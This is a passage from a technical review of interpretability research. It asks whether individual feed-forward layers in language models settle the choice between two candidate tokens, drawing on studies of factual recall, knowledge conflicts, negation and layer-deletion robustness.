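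The tokens Chughtai and colleagues list (countries after one question, cities after another) make that sign change likely, but they did not measure it. It is less clear whether any single layer does this, because they added up all the layers. One layer could promote the correct country and another could cancel it, and the sum would look the same.

The result also concerns direct contributions. To look for indirect ones, the researchers copied all feed-forward outputs at the last position between prompts about different athletes. On average, this did not move the prediction towards the other athlete's sport. For some other relations, the copied outputs had a sizeable effect through later layers, which the researchers did not explain.

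### Lists without repetition

Some questions have several right answers, and a model that lists them has to avoid repeating itself. After "List three cities from France: 1. Paris 2.", the model should rank " Lyon" above " Paris", although " Paris" ranked higher for the first item. This looks like a better place to find a switch, since the same two tokens swap ranks within one text.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied such lists in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They kept only cases where all three answers were correct. The table gives the number of these cases, averaged over three prompt wordings.

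| Task | Subjects | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 118 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 276 | 221 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,235 | 799 |

For each step of the list, they applied the unembedding to the output of every attention and feed-forward layer at the last position to get the logits of each answer's first token. In the middle layers, attention mainly wrote the subject ("France"). From the middle layers on, feed-forward layers raised the logits of all three answers, including those already on the list, much more strongly than attention did. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of the answers already given, and the feed-forward layers' contribution to those answers also fell. The general boost that Chughtai and colleagues saw in an older model therefore also appears in these two, with a correction near the end.

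Feed-forward layers get information about earlier answers, such as "Paris" in a list of French cities, only through attention. To test the effect of this information, Yan and Jia set the attention from the last position to the earlier answer to zero in every layer, and compared the feed-forward outputs with and without it. Access to the earlier answer lowered that answer's logit in the late feed-forward outputs and raised the logits of the answers still to come.

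Of the four conditions for a switch, the trigger is well supported. It is easy to state, it held for cities, songs and films in two models, and the researchers manipulated it directly.

The sign change is plausible, but as with the "an" neuron, differences between contexts don't establish it. If a layer raises " Paris" over " Lyon" by 2 logits when the earlier answer is absent, and including that answer reduces the difference by 1.8, the layer still favours repeating " Paris" by 0.2 logits.

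It is also unknown whether any feed-forward layer changes which answer ranks first. Attention suppresses Paris at the same depth and may already have put Lyon ahead. Yan and Jia did find that late feed-forward outputs at the last position matter. When they added noise to the earlier answers and then restored the outputs of individual components, the probability of the correct next answer rose by up to about 0.55. The effect is large, but the measurement doesn't separate suppressing Paris from promoting Lyon.

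The condition that the layer computes the preference itself is the least well supported. Yan and Jia describe the feed-forward layers as amplifying a suppression that attention has started. If that is right, the layers pass on a preference they receive. The experiment can't settle this, because blocking attention in every layer removes both the information that Paris is on the list and attention's own suppression of Paris. Settling it would require keeping that information in a layer's input while restoring Paris's lead. Yan and Jia had a similar difficulty with promotion, where they could not separate recalling an answer from strengthening one already in the residual stream.

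### From Poland to Warsaw

The best-known case for feed-forward layers that do something more specific comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT-2 Medium one solved example, the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. According to the logit lens, the leading token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on, and the feed-forward output of layer 19 caused the change. They describe this as applying a function, get_capital, to an argument that earlier layers have prepared.

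They then inserted the vector that layer 19 had written for Poland into runs on unrelated prompts that repeated a nonsense pattern, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", so the model was about to predict "China". When the Poland vector replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries tested, the right capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. A vector that turns "brown" into "Brown" worked in 53.5% of cases, and one that turns a verb into its past tense worked in 7.8%.

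These rates are modest for the claim that one vector carries out a function, and the researchers needed six layers to reach them. Replacing the output of a single layer raised the answer's rank, but not to first place. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capital-letter vector worked well, while the other two had weaker effects.

### Why applying a function is not choosing

Suppose, though, that the transplant had worked every time. Would layer 19 then be a switch between " Warsaw" and " Beijing"? The opposite follows. If $o$ is the transplanted vector, its direct contribution to the difference between the two capitals is

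$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}})\cdot o,$$

which is the same number in every prompt, up to the normalising constant. A fixed vector can't favour Warsaw after Poland and Beijing after China.

It can still produce the right capital each time if the residual stream already favours it over other capitals. Say the vector adds 3 to the logit of every capital and subtracts 1 from every country. After the Polish prompt, Poland arrives with a logit of 10, Warsaw with 8 and Beijing with 3, and the update makes them 9, 11 and 6. After the Chinese prompt, China arrives with 10, Beijing with 8 and Warsaw with 3, and the same update puts Beijing on top. The layer changes the winner both times, always from a country to a capital, and the information about *which* capital comes from its input. (Attention still runs between the replaced layers and may add to this, so the arithmetic covers only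 the direct route.)

On this reading, the transplant is closer to the general push in Pythia than it first appears. Both raise answers of one kind, and something else determines which of those answers is chosen. Merullo and colleagues emphasise the comparison between Warsaw and Poland, where the update determines the outcome, while Chughtai and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the right answer and others of its kind, where it doesn't.

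A layer could still be a switch between countries and capitals if it made this update in some contexts and the reverse in others. There is some evidence that the strength of the update varies with context. When Merullo and colleagues left out the solved example, "Poland" was still GPT-2 Medium's top prediction in late layers, but the model then usually began a full sentence with "The". Inserting the vector raised the share of correct capitals from 5.6% to 33.0%, so the model was evidently not making the update strongly enough by itself. Nobody has shown the same layer pushing from capitals back to countries when the prompt calls for it.

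The update also seems to belong to recall from memory. Merullo and colleagues removed the top 24 feed-forward layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a task about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell to 1% when the answer needed a capital letter that the prompt did not contain, but dropped by only 17% when the model could copy the colour as written. (Prompts that contradict the model's memory raise further questions.)

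### A constant inside the layer

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) examined what such a layer writes without any transplant. They used 225 prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of X is", with no solved example, and give most detail for GPT-2 Small. In that model, the capital overtakes the country at layer 10, counting from 0, when the feed-forward output is added.

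Yet that output is almost orthogonal to both tokens, with a cosine of 0.048 to the country and 0.034 to the capital. The logit lens, applied to that output alone, gives both tokens a probability of about zero. Like the low rank of "Paris" in Balogh's test of factual prompts, these values don't rule out a decisive effect on which token the model predicts.

To take the output apart, Lv and colleagues approximated it as a constant vector plus scaled copies of what the layer receives:

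$$\mathrm{MLP} \approx b + \sum_h w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r,$$

where $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ in the same layer, $r$ is the residual stream before that layer's attention, and the $w$'s are single numbers. The formula has no means of selecting a capital, since it can only add a constant and scale what is already there. But when the researchers used it in place of the real feed-forward layers, the average logit of the correct capital hardly changed (13.08 against 13.15). On these prompts, a feed-forward layer apparently doesn't need to select.

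In the plane spanned by the two tokens' unembedding vectors, the constant $b$ of layer 10 has a cosine of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital. I put less weight on this number than on the successful replacement, because a random direction in a plane would score that high about one time in ten.

The choice of capital comes partly from attention. One head in layer 9 copies the country's name to the last position, and its weights also turn some country names directly into their capitals. But all the prompts are about capitals, so a constant that fits them can't show how the layer would respond to a different question.

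If one vector can turn any country into its capital, then Athens − Greece + China should land near Beijing. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) later tested sums of this kind on the internal vectors of a newer model, Llama-2-7b. They got the right word 47% of the time, and 80% when they first transformed the vectors with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. The regularity is real, but the raw residual stream mixes it with much other information, which may help explain why transplants are so unreliable. The study did not examine feed-forward outputs.

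### When adding up cannot work

Everything so far suggests that separate pushes for the subject and the relation can do most of the work. For some facts they cannot. Let Ann's friend be Bo and her rival Cy, while Dan's friend is Cy and his rival Bo. Suppose a model scores Bo minus Cy by adding a number $p$ for the person and a number $q$ for the relation. To get both answers about Ann right, it needs

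$$p_{\text{Ann}} + q_{\text{friend}} > 0 > p_{\text{Ann}} + q_{\text{rival}},$$

so $q_{\text{friend}}$ must be larger than $q_{\text{rival}}$. For Dan, it must be smaller. No choice of numbers works, and some part of the model has to respond to the *combination* of person and relation.

The problem doesn't arise when each relation has its own kind of answer, such as a country or a sport. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an attention-only model that predicts every fact correctly in this easier case. One head adds up all the attributes of the requested type, and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject.

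Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations whose answers all came from the same pool. Attention just averaged over the prompt, so only the feed-forward layer could combine subject and relation.

A small feed-forward layer can provably select the right answer if the subject's vector contains all its answers at once. In the construction used for the proof, each relation has its own block of dimensions within that vector, and the layer passes on the block for the relation in the prompt. A ReLU neuron can do this selection because a large negative input from the wrong relation keeps its output at zero.

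Trained models learned something similar. When the researchers changed the stored answer for one relation, the layer's prediction changed to match if the prompt asked about that relation, and mostly stayed the same if it asked about others. They also replaced all the facts with new random ones, computed matching subject vectors, and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so the layer had learned to select and had not just memorised a table.

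The errors also fit this account. In models too small to store everything, 78 to 84% of errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

This is the strongest evidence in this area that a feed-forward layer can select one answer. The relation triggers the selection, this carries over to new facts, and the layer has to compute the combination because nothing else in the model can. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report the layer's contribution to the difference between two given answers. But the facts are random, so nothing should make the rest of the model consistently favour one answer, and the sign of the layer's contribution very probably changes.

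But the toy model's design forces the layer into this role. The same paper proves that attention could do the selecting instead if it had a separate head for each relation, and real models have many heads. For five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Ravfogel and colleagues show only that a subject's answers can be read linearly from its vector. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, a fitted linear map put the correct answer first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Either an MLP layer or attention could select from such a vector, and they did not repeat the swapping experiments on these models.

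Pretrained models also do part of this work before the last position. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) locates factual recall at two sites in every language model it tests: early layers at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the last position. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that recall at the early site depends mainly on feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but also heavily on attention in Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them. The general push in Pythia-2.8b may therefore be a poor guide to how a Qwen model divides the same task.

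## When the prompt supports rival answers, does one layer settle the choice?

In most of the factual prompts discussed so far, only one answer had strong support. A prompt can also strongly support two answers, by contradicting what the model has learned, quoting documents that disagree, or forbidding the most natural word. A small contribution from one layer could then reverse the order of the two answers, so these prompts are a good place to test whether single layers act as switches.

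### Memory against the prompt

The prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" supports " Google", which the model can copy, and " Apple", which it has learned. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, ran GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts of this form, and the answer in the prompt beat the learned one in 96% of them. To find out why, they measured every layer's direct contribution, at the last position, to the logit difference between the two answers.

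The first five layers contributed almost nothing. In the later layers, attention nearly always contributed more than the feed-forward part, which on average slightly raised the prompt's answer. Two attention heads, in layers 10 and 11, supplied about 70% of all the contributions against the prompt's answer. Both heads attend to " Google" in the prompt and lower its logit, but do little to raise the logit of " Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to " Google" by five, the share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%.

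In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, the last few feed-forward layers instead favoured the remembered answer on average. But averages like these can't show whether any layer reverses its preference with context, because every prompt sets up the conflict in the same way. Suppose a feed-forward layer always adds 0.5 logits to the lead of whatever answer the prompt states. It would favour " Google" over " Apple" in the iPhone prompt, and " Apple" over " Google" in a prompt that begins "Redefine: Android was developed by Apple". Its preference between the two tokens would reverse even though it always favoured the stated answer over the remembered one. Ortu and colleagues did not compare prompts in this way.

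Their data was also flawed. They had meant to keep only prompts for which the model's first choice, without the redefinition, was the correct remembered answer. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met this condition. When Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiments on properly filtered prompts, the main results held, including the larger role of attention.

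Two of their extensions limit what one can conclude, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 27 strongly supported the prompt's answer, but many heads supported the remembered answer. And when the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") instead of repeating the sentence, the logit of the prompt's answer fell markedly. Much of the original effect therefore probably came from copying a repeated sentence.

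Even the heads may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Li and others in which heads switched from supporting memory to supporting the prompt, or vice versa, when the conflict changed slightly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked at conflicts between two facts in the model's memory. Patching 30 well-chosen heads from several layers changed the outcome much more than patching any single attention layer, even though a layer has about as many heads.

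All this concerns the last position, but feed-forward layers also recall facts earlier, at the tokens that name the subject. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied how a false statement in the prompt affects this recall in models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and a question. The models usually answered from memory more often after a picture. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer in 2% of cases after a name and 83% after a picture. The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and it was small for all questions in Gemma-3-27B.

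To explain the gap, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement, from the first layer up to a chosen one. With names, this moved the prediction strongly towards memory. When they also held the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens at their normal values, most of the shift disappeared. So the false statement normally weakens the feed-forward layers' recall of the true fact. With pictures, blocking attention made little difference. They attribute this to timing, since the model takes more layers to recognise a picture, and by then the early feed-forward layers have already recalled the fact.

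This is good evidence about the trigger, because the researchers intervened on it directly. But they found only that the conflict weakens the layers' support for the remembered answer. Nothing in the results suggests that the same layers start to promote the false one. It is also unclear how much any single layer matters, because the main ablations removed five consecutive feed-forward layers at a time.

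### Two documents that disagree

When both answers are in the prompt, memory matters less, and the model must choose between two texts. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one example, the first document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. Their main model was Qwen 0.8B, which has 24 layers.

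They first looked for a direction in the residual stream that indicates which document the model is following. For each answer, they took the vectors entering layer 13 and averaged them over the answer's tokens. If $\mu_1$ is the mean for answers from document 1 and $\mu_2$ the mean for answers from document 2, the direction is

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}.$$

The dot product of a new answer's vector with $\hat{v}$ gives a score, which should be high for answers from document 2 and low for answers from document 1. Assefa and Cho measure how well the score separates the two groups by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen answer from document 2 scores higher than a randomly chosen one from document 1. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On held-out questions, the AUROC was 0.994,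 and it stayed above 0.99 when they swapped the order of the documents.

The near-perfect AUROC comes from scoring the tokens of the answer, and by that point the model has at least begun to write down its choice. Scores taken at the end of the prompt or at the start of the response were much less accurate. The AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had settled on a document before it started to answer.

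Steering provides better evidence. Assefa and Cho added a multiple of $\hat{v}$ to the input of layer 13 at the last 32 prompt tokens and a few tokens around the start of the answer. They tested 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders. The shares in the table exclude responses that could not be matched to one document.

| | Answers from document 2 | Changed to document 2 | Changed to document 1 |
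|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.5% | | |
| Steering towards document 2 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| Steering towards document 1 | 32.2% | 1 | 35 |

A random direction of the same size left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. So the direction does influence the choice, and almost every change was the one predicted. But it is not decisive, since fewer than half of the 97 answers originally from document 1 changed, and only about a third of the 103 from document 2 did.

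The direction can't achieve this by promoting tokens alone, because a fixed vector promotes the same tokens in every prompt, while document 2 may contain a year in one prompt and a person's name in the next. Later layers must turn the signal into a preference for the right token, perhaps by directing attention to one of the documents. A neuron that writes along $\hat{v}$ could therefore have a large effect on the answer even if its direct contribution to the logit difference is close to zero. Under the definition used here, writing to this direction does not by itself count as switching between two tokens.

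### The neurons that write the signal

To find neurons that might produce the signal, Assefa and Cho measured how large a part each one plays in its layer's output. For neuron $j$, the measure is

$$\frac{|a_j|\,\lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert},$$

the length of what the neuron adds divided by the length of what the whole layer adds. They averaged this over the answer's tokens and trained a sparse classifier to predict the chosen document from it. About 156 neurons recurred across five splits of the data, most of them in layers 11 to 14.

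Neuron $j$ pushes along $\hat{v}$ by $a_j\,(w_j \cdot \hat{v})$, and the sum over the selected neurons predicted the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.934. Random sets with the same number of neurons per layer averaged 0.536, although two of the 100 sets matched or beat the selected neurons. Only neurons below layer 13 can count here, because $\hat{v}$ describes the input to layer 13 and the selected neurons in layers 13 and 14 act too late to change it.

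When each layer was considered separately, the selected neurons in layer 3 predicted the choice best (AUROC 0.923), followed by those in layers 7 (0.872), 12 (0.827) and 11 (0.761). AUROC doesn't measure how strongly the neurons push the model toward an answer, so layer 3 may not contribute the most, but the signal clearly doesn't originate in one layer.

A high AUROC also doesn't imply that the push changes sign. If the neurons push towards document 2 by 0.5 and 0.6 in two answers from document 2, and by 0.1 and 0.2 in two answers from document 1, the AUROC is 1 even though the sign never changes. Assefa and Cho give the difference between the two groups' average pushes (0.0365) but not the averages themselves, so it's unclear whether the push reverses or only varies in strength.

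A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that the model needs these neurons. Steering adds the vector from outside, whatever the neurons do, so its success does not show whether they are necessary. The obvious test is to replace the activations of the 156 neurons with their averages and count how many answers change, but the paper and its appendices report no such ablation. The closest experiment, an earlier one, subtracted or rescaled a direction derived from the selected neurons and left the model's behaviour close to normal. Assefa and Cho therefore treat the neurons as a way to locate the signal, not as a way to control the choice.

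Assefa and Cho's appendix also contains evidence that the preference between the two answers arises earlier. On 30 items, they used the logit lens to follow the first tokens of the two answers through the layers. A preference typically appeared between layers 4 and 5, while the neurons' signal appeared only at layer 11. The logit lens is unreliable that early in a model, so the exact depth is doubtful, but Assefa and Cho conclude that the neurons' signal follows the preference. In a small patching experiment on 14 pairs of prompts, a single attention head in layer 11 restored about 65% of the signal. So the neurons may largely be passing on a preference from their input. If so, they fail the condition that a switch must compute the preference itself.

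We don't know what makes the model choose one document over the other. Position alone doesn't explain it, because the model followed the second document about half the time in either order. The direction identifies which document the model follows, but to claim there is a switch, we must also identify the feature of the context that causes the choice.

Assefa and Cho repeated part of the study with Gemma 3 1B. They found a similar direction (AUROC 0.980) and a set of 56 neurons, mostly in layers 6 to 12, whose pushes predicted the chosen document even better than in Qwen (0.974, against 0.546 for random sets). Steering was much less effective, changing the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. Of the 28 changes, 27 went the predicted way, so the effect is rare but unlikely to be chance. Steering also changed the wording of the response more often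 than a random direction did, in 83 runs against 39. The two models' rates are hard to compare because the stated steering strengths (3 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma) may not be on the same scale.

Qwen's choice of document and its disclosure of the conflict seem to depend on different directions at different depths. When the prompt asked it to point out any conflict, Qwen did so in only 35% of 1,500 cases. The best signal of whether it would do so came from layer 17, before the response began. Steering at layers 17 and 23 made it mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had failed to.

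### A forbidden word

An instruction can also compete with the most natural answer. If a prompt asks for the capital of France but bans the word "Paris", the question supports " Paris" and the instruction supports anything else. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested 2,500 such prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (layers 0 to 27). The model broke the ban in 5% of its answers when it would have given the banned word less than 20% of the time without the ban, and in 44% when it would have given the word at least 80% of the time.

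Within this second group, Rana compared the prompts on which the model obeyed with those on which it did not. Under the logit lens, the banned word becomes probable only from layer 22 onwards, and the largest contributions come from the last layer. The table shows what the two parts of layer 27 add to the banned word's logit.

| | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys (465 prompts) | +9.7 | −1.2 |
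| Model disobeys (438 prompts) | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the ban, the feed-forward part's contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of prompts. With the ban, it still strongly promoted the banned word, even when the model did not produce that word. The groups differed only in how strongly it did so, and some of that difference arose because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model produced the banned word.

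These figures don't rule out a switch, because they are the layer's contributions to a single logit. If the layer also adds 11 to the logit of the best alternative, say " City", in both groups, then it raises " City" by 1.3 more than " Paris" when the model obeys, and " Paris" by 1.4 more than " City" when it doesn't. Rana did not measure the alternatives, so the data fit both a constant preference for the banned word and a switch.

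Rana also used patching to study where the ban takes effect. For each layer, Rana copied the residual stream at the last position from the run without the ban into the run with it. In prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, this should bring the banned word back. Copying the stream after layer 25 or any earlier layer raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. The rise was 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27.

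The figure for layer 27 is simply the difference between the two runs, because the stream after the last layer fully determines the prediction. The small effect at layer 25 is more interesting. The copied vector comes from a run without the ban, but layers 26 and 27 can still attend to the instruction at earlier positions. These two layers alone restored about four-fifths of the suppression, measured in probability. That is a large share for two layers, although a late change can look more abrupt in probabilities than in logits.

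It is still unclear which part of these two layers is responsible for the effect. Replacing the attention output of one layer at a time changed the probability by at most 0.10, and Rana did not patch the feed-forward outputs. These numbers come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments after finding errors in the first version.

### Short-term or long-term?

Of the studies in this section, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* comes closest to the direct test, because it patches the feed-forward outputs themselves and uses the same two answer tokens for every prompt. In one experiment, the prompt describes a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, and asks Qwen3-4B whether it is short-term or long-term. The model should answer " short" or " long".

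The rejected answer loses probability in the late layers, which takes longer when that answer is " short". Patching did not support the suspicion that late feed-forward layers cause this drop. The ones that had a consistent effect, layers 27, 28 and 31, mainly raised the right answer, as attention did. The largest of their effects accounted for only 13% of the logit difference between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 31% for attention in layer 24. The rejected answer's decline seems to be the sum of many small contributions.

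When the researchers copied the feed-forward output of the last layer, layer 35, from a short-term prompt into a long-term one, the log-probability of " short" fell by 26% of the full difference between the prompts. Copying in the opposite direction raised it by 17%. The layer's output therefore depends on the context, but it supports " short" less when " short" is correct, which is the opposite of what an amplifier does. The layer resembles neurons near the end of other models whose output opposes what they detect, although the researchers could not rule out an effect of the final normalisation. In either case, layer 35 doesn't settle this choice, because the model favours the right answer despite the layer's opposing effect.

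The same layer has a different role in a second task, where the model chooses between a smaller payment soon and a larger one much later. The four components with the largest effects were attention in layers 24 and 21, followed by the feed-forward outputs of layers 35 and 31. Both feed-forward outputs supported the model's choice. Because a layer that works against the answer in one task can support it in another, even a well-tested description of a layer may not apply to a new kind of prompt.

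The trigger is also less clear than the task's name suggests. In some prompts, the payment had to arrive by a deadline that only the short-term option could meet. The model still chose the long-term option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order in which the prompt listed the two options. If one of these layers does favour the long-term option in some contexts, the stated deadline may not be the reason.

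### "Not an amphibian"

After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model should prefer " dog" to " frog", and removing the "not" should reverse that preference. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, built 648 pairs of prompts like these and tested six models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they compared the logit difference between the two answers with and without the negation.

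In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the negation shifted the logit difference toward the right answer in 97.4% of pairs, but the right answer had the higher logit in only 50.5% of the negated prompts. Without negation, the model was right 95.2% of the time. The other models showed the same pattern. So even for the model as a whole, adding "not" almost always shifts the logits in the right direction, but often not enough to change which answer the model favors.

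As in the earlier example of friends and rivals, the model can't solve this task by adding up separate pushes for "not" and "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues traced how it combines the two in several steps. Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the position of the negated concept. Attention layers around layer 14 then produce output at the last position that fits the whole phrase. For "not gas", for example, this output promotes " solid". Using a language model to check the tokens, they found some that fit the negated phrase among the most promoted in more than 80% of the examples, and some related to the concept itself among the most suppressed in more than 30%. When they restricted attention around layer 14 to the current and first tokens, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply.

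Later attention layers partly undo this by promoting ordinary associations, such as " frog" for amphibians. Restricting attention from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The model therefore often had enough information to answer correctly halfway through its layers, but later attention layers outweighed it.

The feed-forward layers between about 17 and 25 seem to turn the phrase into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues identified these layers because they contribute more to the lead of " dog" over " frog" when "not" is present. As with the "an" neuron, this difference doesn't show whether a layer's contribution changes sign between prompts, though data from the same runs could.

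The researchers did not remove or patch the feed-forward layers on their own either, so the evidence for these layers' role comes from attribution. Sparse autoencoders gave some idea of what the layers contribute. For the prompt about gases, one feature in layer 22 promotes " metal" and " silver", and for the prompt about software that is not open source, a feature in layer 21 promotes " Windows". But the researchers found clear features of this kind for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected by hand.

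On this account, middle attention layers and a series of later feed-forward layers divide the work. A feed-forward layer in the series may well add something new, since going from " solid" to " metal" requires knowledge of materials. But its input already reflects most of the reversal from gases to things that are not gases.

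## Is the choice made at one depth or over many layers?

If one feed-forward layer settles the choice between two tokens, their ranking should change abruptly at that layer. Several studies report abrupt changes, and in some models the change happens at the same layer for almost every set of questions. In other studies, researchers deleted whole layers and most predictions stayed the same, which suggests that the choice builds up gradually. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because most of the studies treat attention and the feed-forward part as one layer.

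### One layer for multiple-choice answers

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They applied the logit lens after every layer, ranked the four letters, and tracked the rank of the letter the model finally chose. If the order were random, this letter's average rank would be 2.5. They define the hard decision layer as the layer where the average rank improves most. The table gives the results for 100 commonsense questions.

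| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank just before | Average rank at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 |

The name fits Qwen best, because from layer 25 onward its final choice ranks first on almost every question. In the other models, later layers still determine the answer to many questions. Llama's accuracy, for example, rises from 63% at its hard decision layer to 80% at the end. This also weakens the paper's suggestion that one could remove the later layers without losing accuracy.

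Every model has some layer with the largest change, so every model has a hard decision layer by definition. The layer's nearly constant position is more informative. In Qwen and Mistral it was the same for all four sets of questions, and in Llama and Granite it came later only on a graduate-level set. It also stayed the same when Qwen and Llama chose among three or five options.

The labels affect how sharp the change is. On a second set of questions, Qwen's accuracy with letters was 70% at layer 25 and 72% at the end. The figures were similar with the numerals 1 to 4, but with roman numerals, accuracy rose from 57% at layer 25 to 77% at the end. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* describes a related effect in Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When the labels were letters such as Q, Z, R and X, these models sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the labels in the prompt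 only in later layers. A model may therefore choose an option at one depth and the token that names it at another.

### The order in which ranks settle

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what the remaining layers do once the top token no longer changes. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on news articles and recorded the layer at which the token at each rank became final. In one example, "toy" became final in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. On average, the top token became final first, then the second, and so on up to the fifth. Models for images and speech showed a similar order.

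They propose that the model works through a series of tasks, one for each rank, with a discrete switch from one task to the next. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the residual stream which rank the model was working on. It was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

But the ranks also settled in order, up to the fourth token, in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights. The order was weaker than in the trained model, but the classifier still scored 86.1% (chance is 33.3%). Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order is inherent to the architecture, so the order alone is not evidence that the model has learned to settle one token before the next.

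Much of the order in which ranks settle may come from simple arithmetic. If 50,257 tokens get random scores from a bell curve, the gap between first and second place is on average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. The top token also has only one neighbour that can take its place, while every other token has two. If each layer then adds small random amounts to the scores, the lower ranks will usually keep changing for longest, even without any switching between tasks.

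An experiment by Lioubashevski and colleagues gives the proposal some support. They chose pairs of positions where GPT-2 XL predicts the same token, but the token takes first place for good at different layers. For example, "artist" does so at layer 25 after "wanted", but only at layer 40 after "the". When they copied the residual stream from layer 25 at "wanted" into the next layer at "the", the top prediction usually stopped changing immediately. Vectors from before layer 25 almost never had this effect. The copied vector evidently contains something that keeps "artist" in first place, but this could be the token's lead, since "artist" already ranks first at layer 25 but not at layer 24. The researchers say they do not know which components are responsible.

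### Predictions that survive the loss of a layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but removing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of Pythia models. In the middle layers, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that removing any single layer except the first barely increases perplexity.

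Lad and colleagues explain this robustness by suggesting that many layers contribute to the prediction and that no single layer usually determines it. They propose four stages with blurred boundaries. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction. From about the middle of the model, many components together turn these features into candidate tokens, and the last layers sharpen the prediction.

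They support the last two stages by counting two kinds of neurons. The output vectors of prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, while those of suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of the model and peak at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons then outnumber them in the last layers. In some Pythia models, predictions also become less certain in those layers, so suppression may partly correct overconfidence. These counts come from the output weights, which show what a neuron could promote or suppress but not whether it changed the prediction in a given text.

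Lad and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers using groups of prediction neurons did better than those using any single neuron. This is consistent with voting but only weak evidence for it, since a classifier with several useful inputs will usually beat one with a single input.

The robustness results are compatible with single layers that decide single predictions. If deleting any one of 30 middle layers changes 5% of the top predictions, then each prediction depends on 1.5 layers on average (30 × 5%). But the average would be the same if most predictions survived every deletion and a few close ones changed with almost every deletion. Telling these cases apart would require recording which predictions each deletion changes. Self-repair can also hide the role of a deleted layer.

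### A default from the first layer

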